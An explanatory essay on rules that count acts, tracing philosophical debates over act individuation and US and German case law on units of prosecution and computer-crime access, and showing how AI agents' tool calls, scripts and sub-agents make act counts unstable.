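# Rules that count acts and how they apply to software agents

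## What is a rule that counts acts, and what do software agents change?

An act-counting rule sets a permission, limit or penalty that applies to each act of some kind, or to a number of such acts. Statutes, contracts, household rules and computer systems contain many of these rules. Anyone who applies one needs to know its unit of count, which is what counts as one act, such as a login, a message or a person affected. Many rules don't state their unit.

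Act-counting rules come in three forms. Some require permission for each act, as when a teenager has to ask every time before borrowing the family car. Some cap the number of acts, as when a fishing licence lets its holder keep five trout a day. Others penalize each act, as when a library charges a fine for every overdue book. The forms can be combined. For example, a fishing authority might fine an angler for each trout over the limit.

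Doubt about what counts as one unit causes a different problem in each form of rule. If the teenager drives to the cinema and then on to a friend's house, a parent may wonder whether that was one borrowing or two, and so whether the teenager should have asked again. Under a cap, it may be unclear whether someone has reached the limit, and under a penalty for each act, how large the total penalty should be. Philosophers dispute whether there is any fact about how many acts a person has done, but anglers and wardens seldom need to settle that because they can count fish.

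### Why counting worked for people

A clerk who has to send 400 letters, and takes three minutes to write, fold and address each one, will need twenty hours. Because each letter takes time and effort, the number of letters is a fair guide to other things a rule-maker cares about. More letters mean more people disturbed. A long series is also good evidence of intention, since hardly anyone spends twenty hours on something by accident. And between any two letters, the clerk has time to reconsider or a supervisor has a chance to notice.

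Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls limits of this kind "latent structural constraints". These are practical difficulties that arise from the state of technology and keep some conduct rare, although nobody designed them as barriers. Surden's example is anonymity, which for a long time got much of its protection from the labour of finding and combining scattered records. Surden argues that societies rely on such difficulties much as they rely on law, mostly without noticing, and that a new technology can remove them suddenly. The essay is about privacy, but its reasoning also fits rules that count acts well. Whoever first set a fine for each letter assumed that a person would write each one by hand, and had no need to say so.

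Counting acts was never an exact measure of harm, since one lit match can do more damage than a thousand letters. Surden made a similar point about structural constraints, which block harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. Rule-makers could accept a rough measure as long as the effort and expense of acting kept the number of acts within the range they had imagined. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers what happens outside that range. It warns that laws meant for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed or scale of an AI system.

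### How an AI agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or an email program. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

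A principal gives an instruction, and the model answers with a tool call, which is one structured instruction to outside software that names a tool, such as "send email", and supplies the details, such as an address and a text. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or stops. Everything the agent does between receiving the principal's instruction and stopping is a run. Many tool calls cause a program to contact a server, and each message that asks a server to do or return something is a request. A tool call can involve no requests, as when it reads a file on the same machine, or dozens, as when it opens a web page.

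Software makes the number of acts a poorer measure of the effort behind them. Scripts do this most, because a script is a short program that can repeat an operation as many times as its author likes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a manager who wants to know which members of a 20-person team have overspent their travel budget. In the older method, the model makes a separate tool call for each person's expenses and takes in more than 2,000 expense lines. In the newer one, it writes a script that fetches all 20 sets of expenses in parallel and gives the model only the names of the two or three people over budget. This could count as one tool call or more than 20. The model launched one script, but the platform also treats each fetch inside it as a tool call, labeled with the script as its caller.

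Software can also pack several operations into one call, or split one operation into many. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) charts a run in which an agent performed 43 actions, including clicks and typing, in 23 tool calls. Programs commonly retry failed requests automatically, so a bad connection raises the count without changing the outcome. An agent can also divide its work among copies of itself. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, which describes a feature of the company's Kimi models, gives a limit of 300 sub-agents working at once and a figure of over 4,000 tool calls for a single task. In Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the main agent oversees 15 steps while the sub-agents carry out up to 4,000, so a count taken only at the main agent would miss the sub-agents' steps.

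Not every agent is fast. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 720 website visits by people, by bots that followed fixed rules, and by agents that used a language model to choose each action. The median time from first to last request was 39 seconds for people, 44 for agents and 4 for bots. A model that has to process every page before it picks the next click is about as slow as a person. If the model instead writes a script to do the repetitive work, it no longer has to process each page itself.

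### An example: telling 400 suppliers a new address

A firm that has moved asks its agent to tell 400 suppliers the new address. The agent writes a script and launches it with one tool call. The script makes one request for each of ten pages of contacts, then one for each of the 400 messages. Twenty messages fail and the script resends them successfully, which brings the total to 10 + 400 + 20 = 430 requests. Suppose the firm had set its agent a limit of "100 actions" for the task.

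| Unit of count | Number in this run | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the firm | 1 | kept |
| Tool call by the model | 1 | kept |
| Page of contacts read | 10 | kept |
| Message delivered | 400 | broken |
| Attempt to send a message | 420 | broken |
| Request to a server | 430 | broken |

It is unclear which row of this table "100 actions" refers to. Specifying a row would not be enough either, because the agent could have done the same job in ways that produce different counts. If the model had made a separate tool call for every page, message and retry, it would have made 430 calls, and a limit of 100 tool calls would have stopped it less than a quarter of the way through. If it had divided the list among five copies, and the failures had fallen evenly, each copy would have read two pages, sent 80 messages and repeated four, making 86 requests in total, so a limit of 100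 requests per copy would never have applied. A single email with 400 hidden recipients, sent without a failure, would have reduced the whole job to 11 requests, and the suppliers would hardly have noticed the difference.

Unlike the clerk with the 400 letters, the script needs almost no extra effort to send the four-hundredth message, so a high number is no longer evidence of persistence. The agent settled on the wording before it sent the first message, and there was no pause afterwards in which anyone might have spotted an error such as a wrong postcode. The harm from that error would still grow with the number of suppliers who received it. Of the things the number of letters used to track, harm is the one a count still tracks best, but only if it counts messages delivered or suppliers reached. A count of tool calls doesn't measure that harm at all, and a count of requests also includes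 page reads and retries.

### How many actions one instruction sets off

The best data on this come from coding agents, which write and run software for their users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, and sometimes to over 100. Typical sessions had about five actions per instruction for novices and 12 for experts. A language model judged expertise from the transcripts. The figure rose to about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. The study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and where one would expect the longest chains of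 actions.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged the daily work of 43 developers with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found nearly the same mean, 10.8 tool calls per instruction, but the median was 2. At least a quarter of instructions led to no tool calls, and about one in a hundred led to 113 or more. The sample is small and comes from the researchers' own use, but such a skewed distribution makes the average a poor guide for setting a cap. A limit of 100 tool calls per instruction would almost never take effect, and when it did, it would affect the longest jobs.

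*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The sessions contain more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

Agents that work unattended make more tool calls. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from the cloud agents of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer gives such an agent a task, and the agent works alone until it submits a result. The sessions with usable logs averaged 45.6 tool calls, about four times the figures for interactive use. These numbers need to be compared with care because the studies use different terms. Richards and colleagues note that their "session" is what other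 studies call a turn or a prompt. Zhu and colleagues use "request" to mean a user's instruction, while an engineer who runs a server would use it to mean a message from a program.

Practice also changes quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months among its own staff. Deployed agents as a whole needed input sooner at about that time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and asked how many "steps or cycles" a system could execute before it required a user's input. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents ran for at most ten.

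The coding figures count only tool calls, so the firm's mailing to its suppliers would count as a single action. This leaves a large gap, because a shell command, which is a typed order to a computer's operating system, can start a script of any length. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues collected, and shell interaction made up 37% of those in *AgentLogs*. These averages don't show how many operations each command carried out. Grouping calls into runs can be just as hard. Anthropic had no reliable way to do this for the separate calls that reach its general-purpose service, so it had to study them one at a time.

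GitHub, which sells the use of software agents, has already had to abandon the unit it used to count that use. Its coding assistant, Copilot, came with a monthly cap of 300 "premium requests" on one individual plan and 1,500 on a more expensive one. GitHub had to define the term in its documentation, and chose to count the prompts a user sends but not the tool calls an agent makes on its own. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) set the price of a session with its coding agent at one premium request, however many files the agent changed. Less than a year later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop the count from 1 June for everyone except some annual subscribers. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub was no longer willing to cover the extra cost of the longer sessions. It now charges by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads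 or writes.

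## Is there a fact about how many acts someone has done?

GitHub invented the premium request, so it could define the unit and later drop it. Acts are not an invented unit, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how to count them. Criminal courts have faced a version of the question for much longer, because the length of a prison sentence can depend on the answer. Most of the philosophy concerns whether several descriptions fit one act, while a judge more often needs to know where one act ends and the next begins. Once someone has settled what counts as one act, there is usually a plain fact about how many there were.

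### One act under many descriptions

The best-known example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. He knows that someone has poisoned the source, and he means to kill the people in the house. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling the tank and poisoning the household. Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions, where each after the first gives the intention behind the one before. The man moves his arm to pump, pumps to refill the tank, and refills the tank to poison the household, but he never has to do anything beyond moving his arm.

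This view is useful for judging excuses. In another of Anscombe's examples, reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. On her view, sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are one act, which the man knows about under the first description but not the second.

Donald Davidson made a similar case with a light switch. He flips the switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He argued that this is one action, a movement of the hand, and that the longer descriptions only mention more of its effects. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a set of university course notes, compares this to typing on "the laptop" and on "the computer on my desk", which are the same machine.

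Davidson also had an argument from grammar. "Brutus stabbed Caesar in the back with a knife" implies "Brutus stabbed Caesar in the back", and both imply "Brutus stabbed Caesar". This is easy to explain if the first sentence reports a single event and lists several facts about it: it was a stabbing, Brutus did it, it happened to Caesar, it was in the back, and it was with a knife. The shorter sentences then follow because they list only some of the same facts.

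Joel Feinberg called the way people stretch and squeeze such descriptions the "accordion effect". Suppose someone turns a key, opens a door and startles the man inside, who dies of a heart attack. We can squeeze the description to "turned a key" or stretch it to "killed a man". This doesn't show that there was only one act, because a philosopher who thinks the killing was a further act can agree that speakers choose how many of the consequences to mention.

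### Many acts, or one act with parts

Alvin Goldman has defended the opposite view since 1970. In *Action and Crime*, Goldman (1994) starts from the principle that if X and Y are the same thing, whatever is true of X is true of Y. Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing caused Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not, since Dolly's falling asleep had no effect on Molly. By Goldman's principle, the playing and the putting to sleep must therefore be two acts.

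The word "by" raises a similar difficulty. A chess player checkmates an opponent by moving the queen, and gives the opponent a heart attack by checkmating him. If giving the heart attack and moving the queen were the same act, the player would also have moved the queen by checkmating the opponent, which is backwards. Two supposedly identical acts can also have different causes. A man who has just quarrelled with his wife answers the phone and says "hello" very loudly. The quarrel explains why he said it loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway.

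Goldman counts one act for each property that a person exemplifies in acting, so saying "hello" is one act and saying it loudly is another. Critics think this counts too many acts. Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, objected that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, Mary has been kissed only once. Goldman replies that there was only one kissing. There was also one kissing tenderly and one kissing on the cheek, but these belong to different kinds, and no kind has two instances. This keeps the number of kisses at one, but it makes the total number of acts depend on how many kinds we distinguish, so nobody could use that total to set a limit or a fine.

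Moore argued that the piano sentence is true and merely sounds odd. Saying that the most discussed event of the decade caused a lot of discussion also sounds odd, but only because the sentence repeats itself. Goldman answers that "putting Dolly to sleep" contains no information about Molly, so repetition can't be what makes the piano sentence odd. This seems right, so Moore needs another explanation.

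Judith Jarvis Thomson and others took a third position, that larger acts have smaller ones as parts. On this view, a killing contains the shooting and some of what follows, up to the victim's death, so the shooting is neither identical to the killing nor wholly separate from it. McCann's *Individuating Actions* (1983) is more conciliatory still, and tries to accommodate finely divided actions alongside broader ones.

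### When does a killing take place?

The three positions differ on when an act happens. Suppose a queen poisons the king on Monday and dies herself on Tuesday, and the king dies on Wednesday. If the killing is the same act as pouring the poison, it was over on Monday, so the king died two days after the queen killed him. Thomson found that unacceptable. But if the killing has the death as a part, it lasts until Wednesday, and the queen is still killing the king after her own death, which Davidson and Moore found worse.

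Moore avoids the problem by saying that the queen's act happened on Monday but became a killing only on Wednesday, when it acquired the property of having caused a death. Goldman, perhaps surprisingly, doesn't insist on the longer period. He thinks the killing can be a separate act from the pouring and still occupy the same few seconds on Monday, though he calls the matter "rather indeterminate".

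Courts date the same killing differently for different purposes. Murder requires the intention to kill at the time of the act, and for this requirement courts date the killing to Monday. When they apply a statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for prosecution, they date it to Wednesday. Williams (1994), in *The actus reus of Dr. Caligari*, thinks this is right. In Williams's view, philosophy should explain why it is hard to say when A killed B, just as it should explain why it is hard to say when a man becomes bald. But it can't be expected to supply the answer, because nobody needs one without some special reason, such as a legal one.

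### Redescription and segmentation

All of these arguments are about redescription, that is, whether two descriptions pick out the same act. In *Action and aberration*, Hornsby (1994) states the disputed point as whether there is only one action when a person does one thing by doing another. No one in the debate denies that the person has done two things. They disagree about whether doing one was the same event as doing the other.

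Segmentation is the question of where one act stops and the next begins. Suppose the man at the pump works the handle 200 times, with a break for lunch, and a rule charges him £1 for each act of pumping. He might owe £1 for the whole job, £2 for the two sessions or £200 for the strokes. Anscombe's, Goldman's and Thomson's theories are each compatible with all three bills. Anscombe's one act with four descriptions could be a stroke, a session or the job. Goldman would find a moving, a pumping, a refilling and a poisoning in whichever stretch we picked. On Thomson's view, the strokes can be parts of the sessions and the sessions parts of the job. That is sensible, but it gives no reason to charge for one level rather than another.

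Davidson proposed a general test, that events are the same if they have exactly the same causes and effects. By that test, two strokes of the pump are different events. The morning's session is also a different event from either stroke, so the test doesn't settle whether to count strokes or sessions.

The philosophers were mostly trying to answer a different question, so this isn't a failure on their part. But someone applying an act-counting rule nearly always needs a way to divide conduct into separate acts, and has to look for it elsewhere.

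### How criminal courts count offences

American courts identify the "unit of prosecution", the stretch of conduct that a criminal statute treats as one offence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ebeling v. Morgan* (1915), a man had pleaded guilty to cutting open six mail bags in a railway postal car on a single day in 1910. He was sentenced to three years for each bag, with one term running concurrently, for a total of fifteen years. After serving the first three years, he sought release, arguing that he had committed only one offence.

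The Court disagreed. The statute punished anyone who cut "any mail bag" with intent to steal the mail, and the Court concluded that Congress had meant to protect each bag. It accepted that the cutting was "in a sense continuous", but held that he completed the offence each time he cut a bag.

The Court contrasted this with an old English case, *Crepps v. Durden*, about a man who had worked at his trade on a Sunday. Lord Mansfield held that he had committed one offence that day, however many things he did for however many customers, and remarked that a tailor does not commit a new offence with every stitch. A tailor's stitches and a thief's cuts are similar movements, but lawmakers had forbidden different things, carrying on a trade on a Sunday in one case and damaging a mail bag in the other.

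*Blockburger v. United States* (1932) involved both segmentation and redescription. Blockburger sold someone ten grains of morphine. Shortly after delivery, the buyer paid for eight more grains, which arrived the next day. Blockburger argued that this was one continuing offence. The Supreme Court held that there were two sales and therefore two offences, because the statute penalized each unlawful sale rather than the business of selling.

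The Court quoted two tests from Wharton's standard treatise on criminal law. Under the first, the number of offences depends on whether the law prohibits the individual acts or the course of action that they make up. Under the second, it depends on whether the acts came from one impulse or several. Both tests gave two offences in Blockburger's case, since the second sale was a new bargain. But they can give different counts. Ebeling may well have had a single impulse, to rob a mail car, and he still committed six offences. The first test fits the decisions better.

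The second sale also violated another section of the same act, which required a written order from the buyer. This was one sale under two descriptions, and the Court held that there are two offences if each provision requires proof of a fact that the other doesn't. American courts still use this test. Blockburger therefore received three consecutive five-year terms for two sales. The Court said this seemed unduly severe, but left it to Congress to change.

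In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Bell had driven two women across a state line on one trip, in breach of the Mann Act, which made it a crime to transport "any woman or girl" between states for prostitution. The lower courts gave him two consecutive terms of two and a half years, reasoning that he had a separate unlawful purpose for each woman. The Supreme Court found one offence. Congress could have made transporting each woman a separate offence, but it had not clearly done so, and the Court applied the rule of lenity, which resolves such doubt in favour of the lighter punishment.

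"Any woman or girl" looks very much like "any mail bag", a phrase the Court in *Ebeling* had thought too plain to need much discussion. A lawyer could distinguish the cases because Ebeling cut each bag separately, while Bell made one journey, but the Court in *Bell* didn't rely on that difference. It declined to compare the facts with those of earlier decisions because it thought answers given under other statutes would not help.

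In German law, an offender's sentence depends on how many acts they committed. Under section 52 of the criminal code, a person whose single act breaks several provisions, or breaks one provision several times, receives one penalty. Under sections 53 and 54, a person who commits separate acts receives a combined sentence, which must be lower than the sum of the individual ones. Courts therefore need a doctrine of unity of action (*Handlungseinheit*). One decision that leads to one bodily movement is one act. Several movements can form a "natural" unity if a single intention runs through them and they are so close in time and place that an observer would see one event, as with a series of punches. Courts also used to merge similar offences committed over months or years into one "continued act", until the Federal Court of Justice largely abandoned the practice in 1994.

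Killing ten people with a bomb can thus be one act in Germany, though the number of deaths can still make the single penalty more severe. The number of acts matters much less there than it did for Ebeling, whose sentence grew by three years with nearly every bag. EU data protection law similarly caps the total fine for linked processing operations.

### Does the count depend on the purpose of the rule?

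The fullest attempt to connect the two literatures is Moore's *Act and Crime* (1993). Moore identifies every act with a bodily movement, much as Davidson did, and uses the metaphysics of action to interpret several doctrines of criminal law. Counting offences by counting movements would fit this view, but it would give only one offence if Smith killed both Jones and Long with one shot, since Smith moved a finger only once. Smith surely deserves more punishment than if only Jones had died.

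So Moore drops the metaphysics of action at this point. *More on 'Act and Crime'* (1994), Moore's reply to critics, explains why. The US Constitution forbids punishing a person twice for the same offence, and Moore thinks that rule is meant to keep punishment in proportion to what the offender deserves. A court applying the rule should therefore count wrongs, and Smith committed two.

Goldman thinks that a finer division of acts handles such cases more naturally. On this view, Smith performed two killings, and a drunk driver who speeds along the wrong side of the road performs three acts, each of which breaks a different law. But someone who throws one punch may then have committed both battery and aggravated battery, and the law isn't meant to punish that person for both. Goldman therefore proposes that in this context "the same act" means everything that arises from one basic movement,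 such as throwing the punch.

The remedy works for a single punch, but it assumes we know where one punch ends and another begins. It also means that Goldman counts finely for the driver and coarsely for the punch. Moore starts from the opposite metaphysics, and he also changes what he counts, from movements to wrongs. Both philosophers adjust their count to suit the legal purpose even though they disagree about what an act is, which is good evidence that the purpose mostly determines the count.

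Moore would resist the broadest version of this conclusion. Williams holds that criminal law has its own aims, which should guide how it describes what people do. Moore replies that the main aim of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve, and that what they deserve is a moral fact, independent of anyone's purposes. On that view, lawmakers can't choose how many wrongs Smith committed. This is plausible for killings but much less so for fishing limits, since no moral fact makes catching the sixth trout of the day a separate wrong before somebody sets the limit at five.

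In *Action Individuation*, Maher takes the dependence on rules further than either, arguing that actions in general differ by their normative role, meaning what permits them and what they permit in turn. If so, the lawyers' practice follows from what actions are. The theory is less helpful to someone drafting a new rule, who has to choose a unit before the rule exists to supply one.

The number of offences depends on more than purpose, as *Gore v. United States* (1958) shows. The defendant sold narcotics once on each of two days, and each sale broke three laws. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the laws shared a single purpose, to stop non-medicinal sales, but it upheld three consecutive terms for one of the sales because Congress had passed the laws at different times and given each its own penalty.

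A count is not arbitrary just because it depends on purpose. Once the Court had settled on the mail bag as the unit, the number was six under any theory of action.

### When the purpose is itself unclear

The Mann Act had at least two purposes that bear on the count. Congress wanted to keep people who ran prostitution from using interstate transport, which suggests counting trips, and to protect women from exploitation, which suggests counting women. Three justices in *Bell* thought the Act was plainly meant to protect each woman, and complained that the majority had made things easier for anyone who transported women "by the bus load". The majority conceded that a skilled lawyer could argue reasonably for either reading.

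The Court applied lenity without establishing which purpose Congress had in mind. This also left open many questions about how to count offences in longer courses of conduct. In *McCray v. U.S.* (1972), a justice asked whether a man who travels around the country with one woman, in one continuous enterprise, commits a new offence each time they cross a state line. The justice also asked whether a series of inducements to the same woman is one offence or many. Even if doubt should favour the smaller number, judges still have to decide how much doubt is enough, and the justices in *Bell* split six to three on whether there was any.

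Lenity is also a principle about punishment, so it doesn't directly help a parent deciding whether a teenager borrowed the car once or twice, or a warden applying a cap that doesn't state its unit. If the purpose of such a rule is unclear and its author can't be asked, there may be no fact about how many acts there were.

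## What counts as one access under computer-crime law?

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without permission. It does not define "access" or provide a way to tell one access from two. A Massachusetts court, applying a similar state law, has counted logins. Federal prosecutors sometimes bring a separate charge for each account and sometimes combine more than a hundred accounts in a single charge. In England, a teenager's program sent a company an enormous number of emails, and the High Court treated them as the result of one act, starting the program.

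### The offence and the $5,000 loss

Congress passed its first computer-crime law in 1984 and rewrote most of it two years later. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) repeats the popular story that the law began with *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film and asked advisers whether that could really happen.

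The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act now contains seven offences, including espionage, extortion and trafficking in passwords. The broadest is in subsection (a)(2), in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer, either without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation they have, and obtaining information as a result. Any information counts if it comes from a "protected computer", which includes every computer connected to the internet.

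The basic maximum penalty is a year in prison. It rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. These maximums apply to each offence, so a defendant faces a far longer possible sentence for ten offences than for one.

A victim can also sue, but only after suffering one of five kinds of harm. Four of them concern medical care, physical injury, public safety and certain government computers, so a business will usually rely on the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. "Loss" means reasonable costs, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring data, plus revenue lost while a service was down.

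The number of accesses has no bearing on this total. If someone breaks into a firm's system 400 times and each intrusion costs $12 to investigate, the firm has lost $4,800 and can't sue on this ground. A single intrusion that costs $6,000 to repair is enough. Under the Act, accesses are counted to establish an offence, but whether a victim can sue on this ground depends on the total loss in dollars.

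The same total affects some criminal penalties. A person who deliberately damages a computer by sending it harmful code faces up to one year in prison, or up to ten if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. Prosecutors used this provision in a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2026). Unlike private claimants, prosecutors may also include losses from a "related course of conduct" that affected other computers. Damaging ten or more computers within a year also raises the maximum to ten years, however small the loss.

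According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the $5,000 total was part of the damage offence itself before 2008. Someone who caused $4,000 of loss and none of the other listed harms did not commit that offence then, but would commit a less serious version of it today.

### Gates that are up or down

The leading case on authorisation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. The acquaintance was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but he knew his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and he received 18 months in prison.

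The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It understood "access" in the computing sense, as entering a system or part of one, such as a folder or database. A court therefore has to establish whether the person could enter the system and, if so, whether they could enter the part that held the information. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". An employee who is allowed into Folder Y but not Folder X commits the offence by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. If misusing permitted access were an offence, the Court reasoned, anyone who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

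This test does not depend on the number of accesses, because someone entitled to use a system remains entitled however often they use it. Van Buren ran one search, but the result would have been the same if he had looked up 10,000 plates for the same bribe, because he would still have been entitled to use the database. The test also does not determine how many offences a person commits by repeatedly accessing a system they are not entitled to use.

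The owner of a system could try to make the gate close after a set number of uses. If the police database locked each officer out after 50 searches a day, an officer who ran the fifty-first through a colleague's account would seem to have bypassed a closed gate. A written policy of "no more than 50 searches a day" is harder to classify. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that the Court didn't settle whether a gate has to be a technical barrier. But the Court did object to making criminal liability depend on how an employer words a policy, which is a reason to doubt that a written cap would be enough.

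The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that public websites do not require authorisation to access. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Computer Crimes* (2025) summarises that decision as limiting the offence to computers that require authorisation. On that view, reading public pages is not a crime under this provision, whether someone reads one page or a million. When a site requires a login, people can also disagree about whose permission authorises access, as they do in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that shops through its users' own accounts.

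### One login, one offence

The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Piersall* (2006) deals directly with how to count accesses. The state law forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without authorisation, or staying in one after learning that the access is unauthorised. Unlike the federal offence, the state offence doesn't require the intruder to obtain any information. The maximum penalty is 30 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both.

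Piersall and his former wife were still fighting over custody of their daughter. He learned his former wife's email password from the daughter, who was about four, and printed messages between his former wife and her fiancé. He then mailed 18 of the printouts to the fiancé's former wife. Prosecutors charged him with 15 counts of unauthorised access, identically worded and covering the same period of almost a year. The jury convicted him on every count. Being convicted on 15 counts instead of one raised his maximum jail term for these offences from 30 days to 450 in theory, but the judge gave him a year of probation for all 15 together.

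Nobody at the trial explained why there were 15 counts. There were 18 emails, and the printouts had 13 different dates in their bottom corners. The prosecutor told the jury to "forget that there's fifteen counts". The judge didn't tell the jurors how to determine the number of violations, and gave them one verdict form for the first count and another for the remaining 14.

On appeal, both sides agreed that each unauthorised login is a separate offence, no matter how many documents the intruder opens during it, and the court adopted that rule. Because the sides agreed, the court had little reason to test the rule against harder cases.

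The court supported the rule with two analogies. It reasoned that an intruder completes an offence with each login, just as the thief in *Ebeling v. Morgan* completed one each time he cut open a mail bag. The second analogy came from the law of theft, under which a thief who takes several letters from a mailbox at the same time commits one theft. Similarly, the state's highest court had found only one larceny when a group attached a fake night-deposit box to a bank and collected deposits from seven customers. On this reasoning, an intruder commits one offence per login, however many emails he opens.

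The comparison with letters could also work for the federal offence, even though that offence requires the intruder to obtain information. A thief who grabs ten letters obtains ten things but commits one theft.

The prosecution then had to show how many logins there had been. It pointed to the 13 dates and asked the court to uphold 13 convictions. The court refused because no witness had explained what the dates meant. Piersall might have saved several emails during one login and printed them on different days. A log from the email provider would probably have shown the number of logins, but the trial had dealt only with the emails. Piersall's written admission that he had the printouts was enough to prove one unauthorised access. The court therefore upheld one conviction, reversed the other 14, and told the trial court to reconsider the sentence.

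### When software does the logging in

In a footnote, the court used the state law's wording to define a login as using a "password or other authentication to gain access". This unit makes sense for someone who types a password, because each login requires a decision and begins a visit. Programs authenticate for technical reasons that may be unrelated to a decision or the start of a visit.

Many services check a password once and then issue a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of the password until the token expires. A token may last an hour or several weeks. Other services require a password or key with every request. A program can also run as several simultaneous copies, called processes, which can share a token or each get their own.

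Suppose an intruder's program checks someone's mailbox once an hour for 30 days, making one request each time. That is 720 requests in total.

| How the program authenticates | Password logins in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Password once, then a token valid for 30 days | 1 |
| Password once a day, then a token valid for 24 hours | 30 |
| Five processes sharing one 30-day token | 1 |
| Five processes, each with its own 30-day token | 5 |
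| Password with every request | 720 |

The intruder reads the same mail in every row, and the owner suffers the same loss of privacy. At 30 days in jail for each offence, the maximum total sentence would range from 30 days to about 59 years, depending on a setting chosen by the email provider or on how the programmer divided up the work.

Using a token should perhaps count as an access, since presenting one is arguably "other authentication". Every row would then come to 720. A court could instead treat the token as only continuing a visit that began with the password, which would fit the distinction in *Piersall* between getting in and looking around.

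The last row is harder because each request both authenticates and fetches something. If a program fetched Piersall's 18 emails with one such request for each, counting logins would give 18 offences, while ignoring the number of documents would give one. To find only one offence, a court would have to group the requests by something other than authentication, such as the account, time period or purpose.

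### Accounts and schemes in the Weiss case

Federal prosecutors grouped some acts this way in *United States v. Weiss*. The indictment alleges that between about 2015 and January 2023, Matthew Weiss, who coached football at the University of Michigan, got into the email, social media and cloud storage accounts of more than 3,300 people, most of them female college athletes, and downloaded intimate photographs and videos. He allegedly guessed or reset their passwords, partly with personal details from athlete databases kept by Keffer Development Services.

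The indictment has 24 counts. Each of the first ten concerns one woman's account, and the next ten charge identity theft based on the same logins. The last four each cover a group of accounts:

- Count 21 covers about 150 accounts on Keffer's servers.
- Count 22 covers more than 40 customers of an unnamed technology provider.
- Count 23 covers more than 25 email accounts of Michigan alumni.
- Count 24 covers more than five accounts of current or former students at Westmont College.

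Weiss asked the court to dismiss Counts 21 to 24 for duplicity, which means charging more than one offence in a single count. A guilty verdict on such a count may conceal disagreement among jurors, since some might believe that Weiss broke into one alumni account and others that he broke into a different one. He also objected to Counts 21 to 23 for multiplicity, the opposite fault, which means charging one offence in several counts. A defendant could then be punished twice for the same act.

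Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected both objections in his 6 July 2026 *Opinion and Order Denying Defendant's "Omnibus" Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. On duplicity, he held that prosecutors may generally charge several violations together as one continuing scheme if this doesn't harm the defence. The judge can tell jurors they must all agree on at least one particular intrusion. An appeals court had approved the same solution for a count that covered six trips. Weiss had also complained that he couldn't tell which intrusions he would have to answer, but the government said it had given him records of specific ones, and he didn't dispute this. Prosecutors also couldn't bring new charges later for other accounts in the same scheme, since a verdict on the scheme would cover them all.

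Weiss had a stronger case on multiplicity. Count 23 may include the same Michigan account as Count 4, and Count 22 may overlap with five of the earlier counts. Lawson accepted this but thought it was too early to dismiss any counts. If the jury convicts Weiss twice for identical conduct, the court can enter judgment on only one of the convictions.

The government said that charging by scheme is typical in these cases and gives up the chance of greater punishment in return for efficiency. Each access count against Weiss carries a maximum of five years, so 150 separate counts for the Keffer accounts would carry a combined maximum of 750 years, compared with five for Count 21. But the government can win a conviction on Count 21 by proving only one of those intrusions. If the Massachusetts prosecutors had charged a single scheme, they would not have needed to prove how many times Piersall logged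 in.

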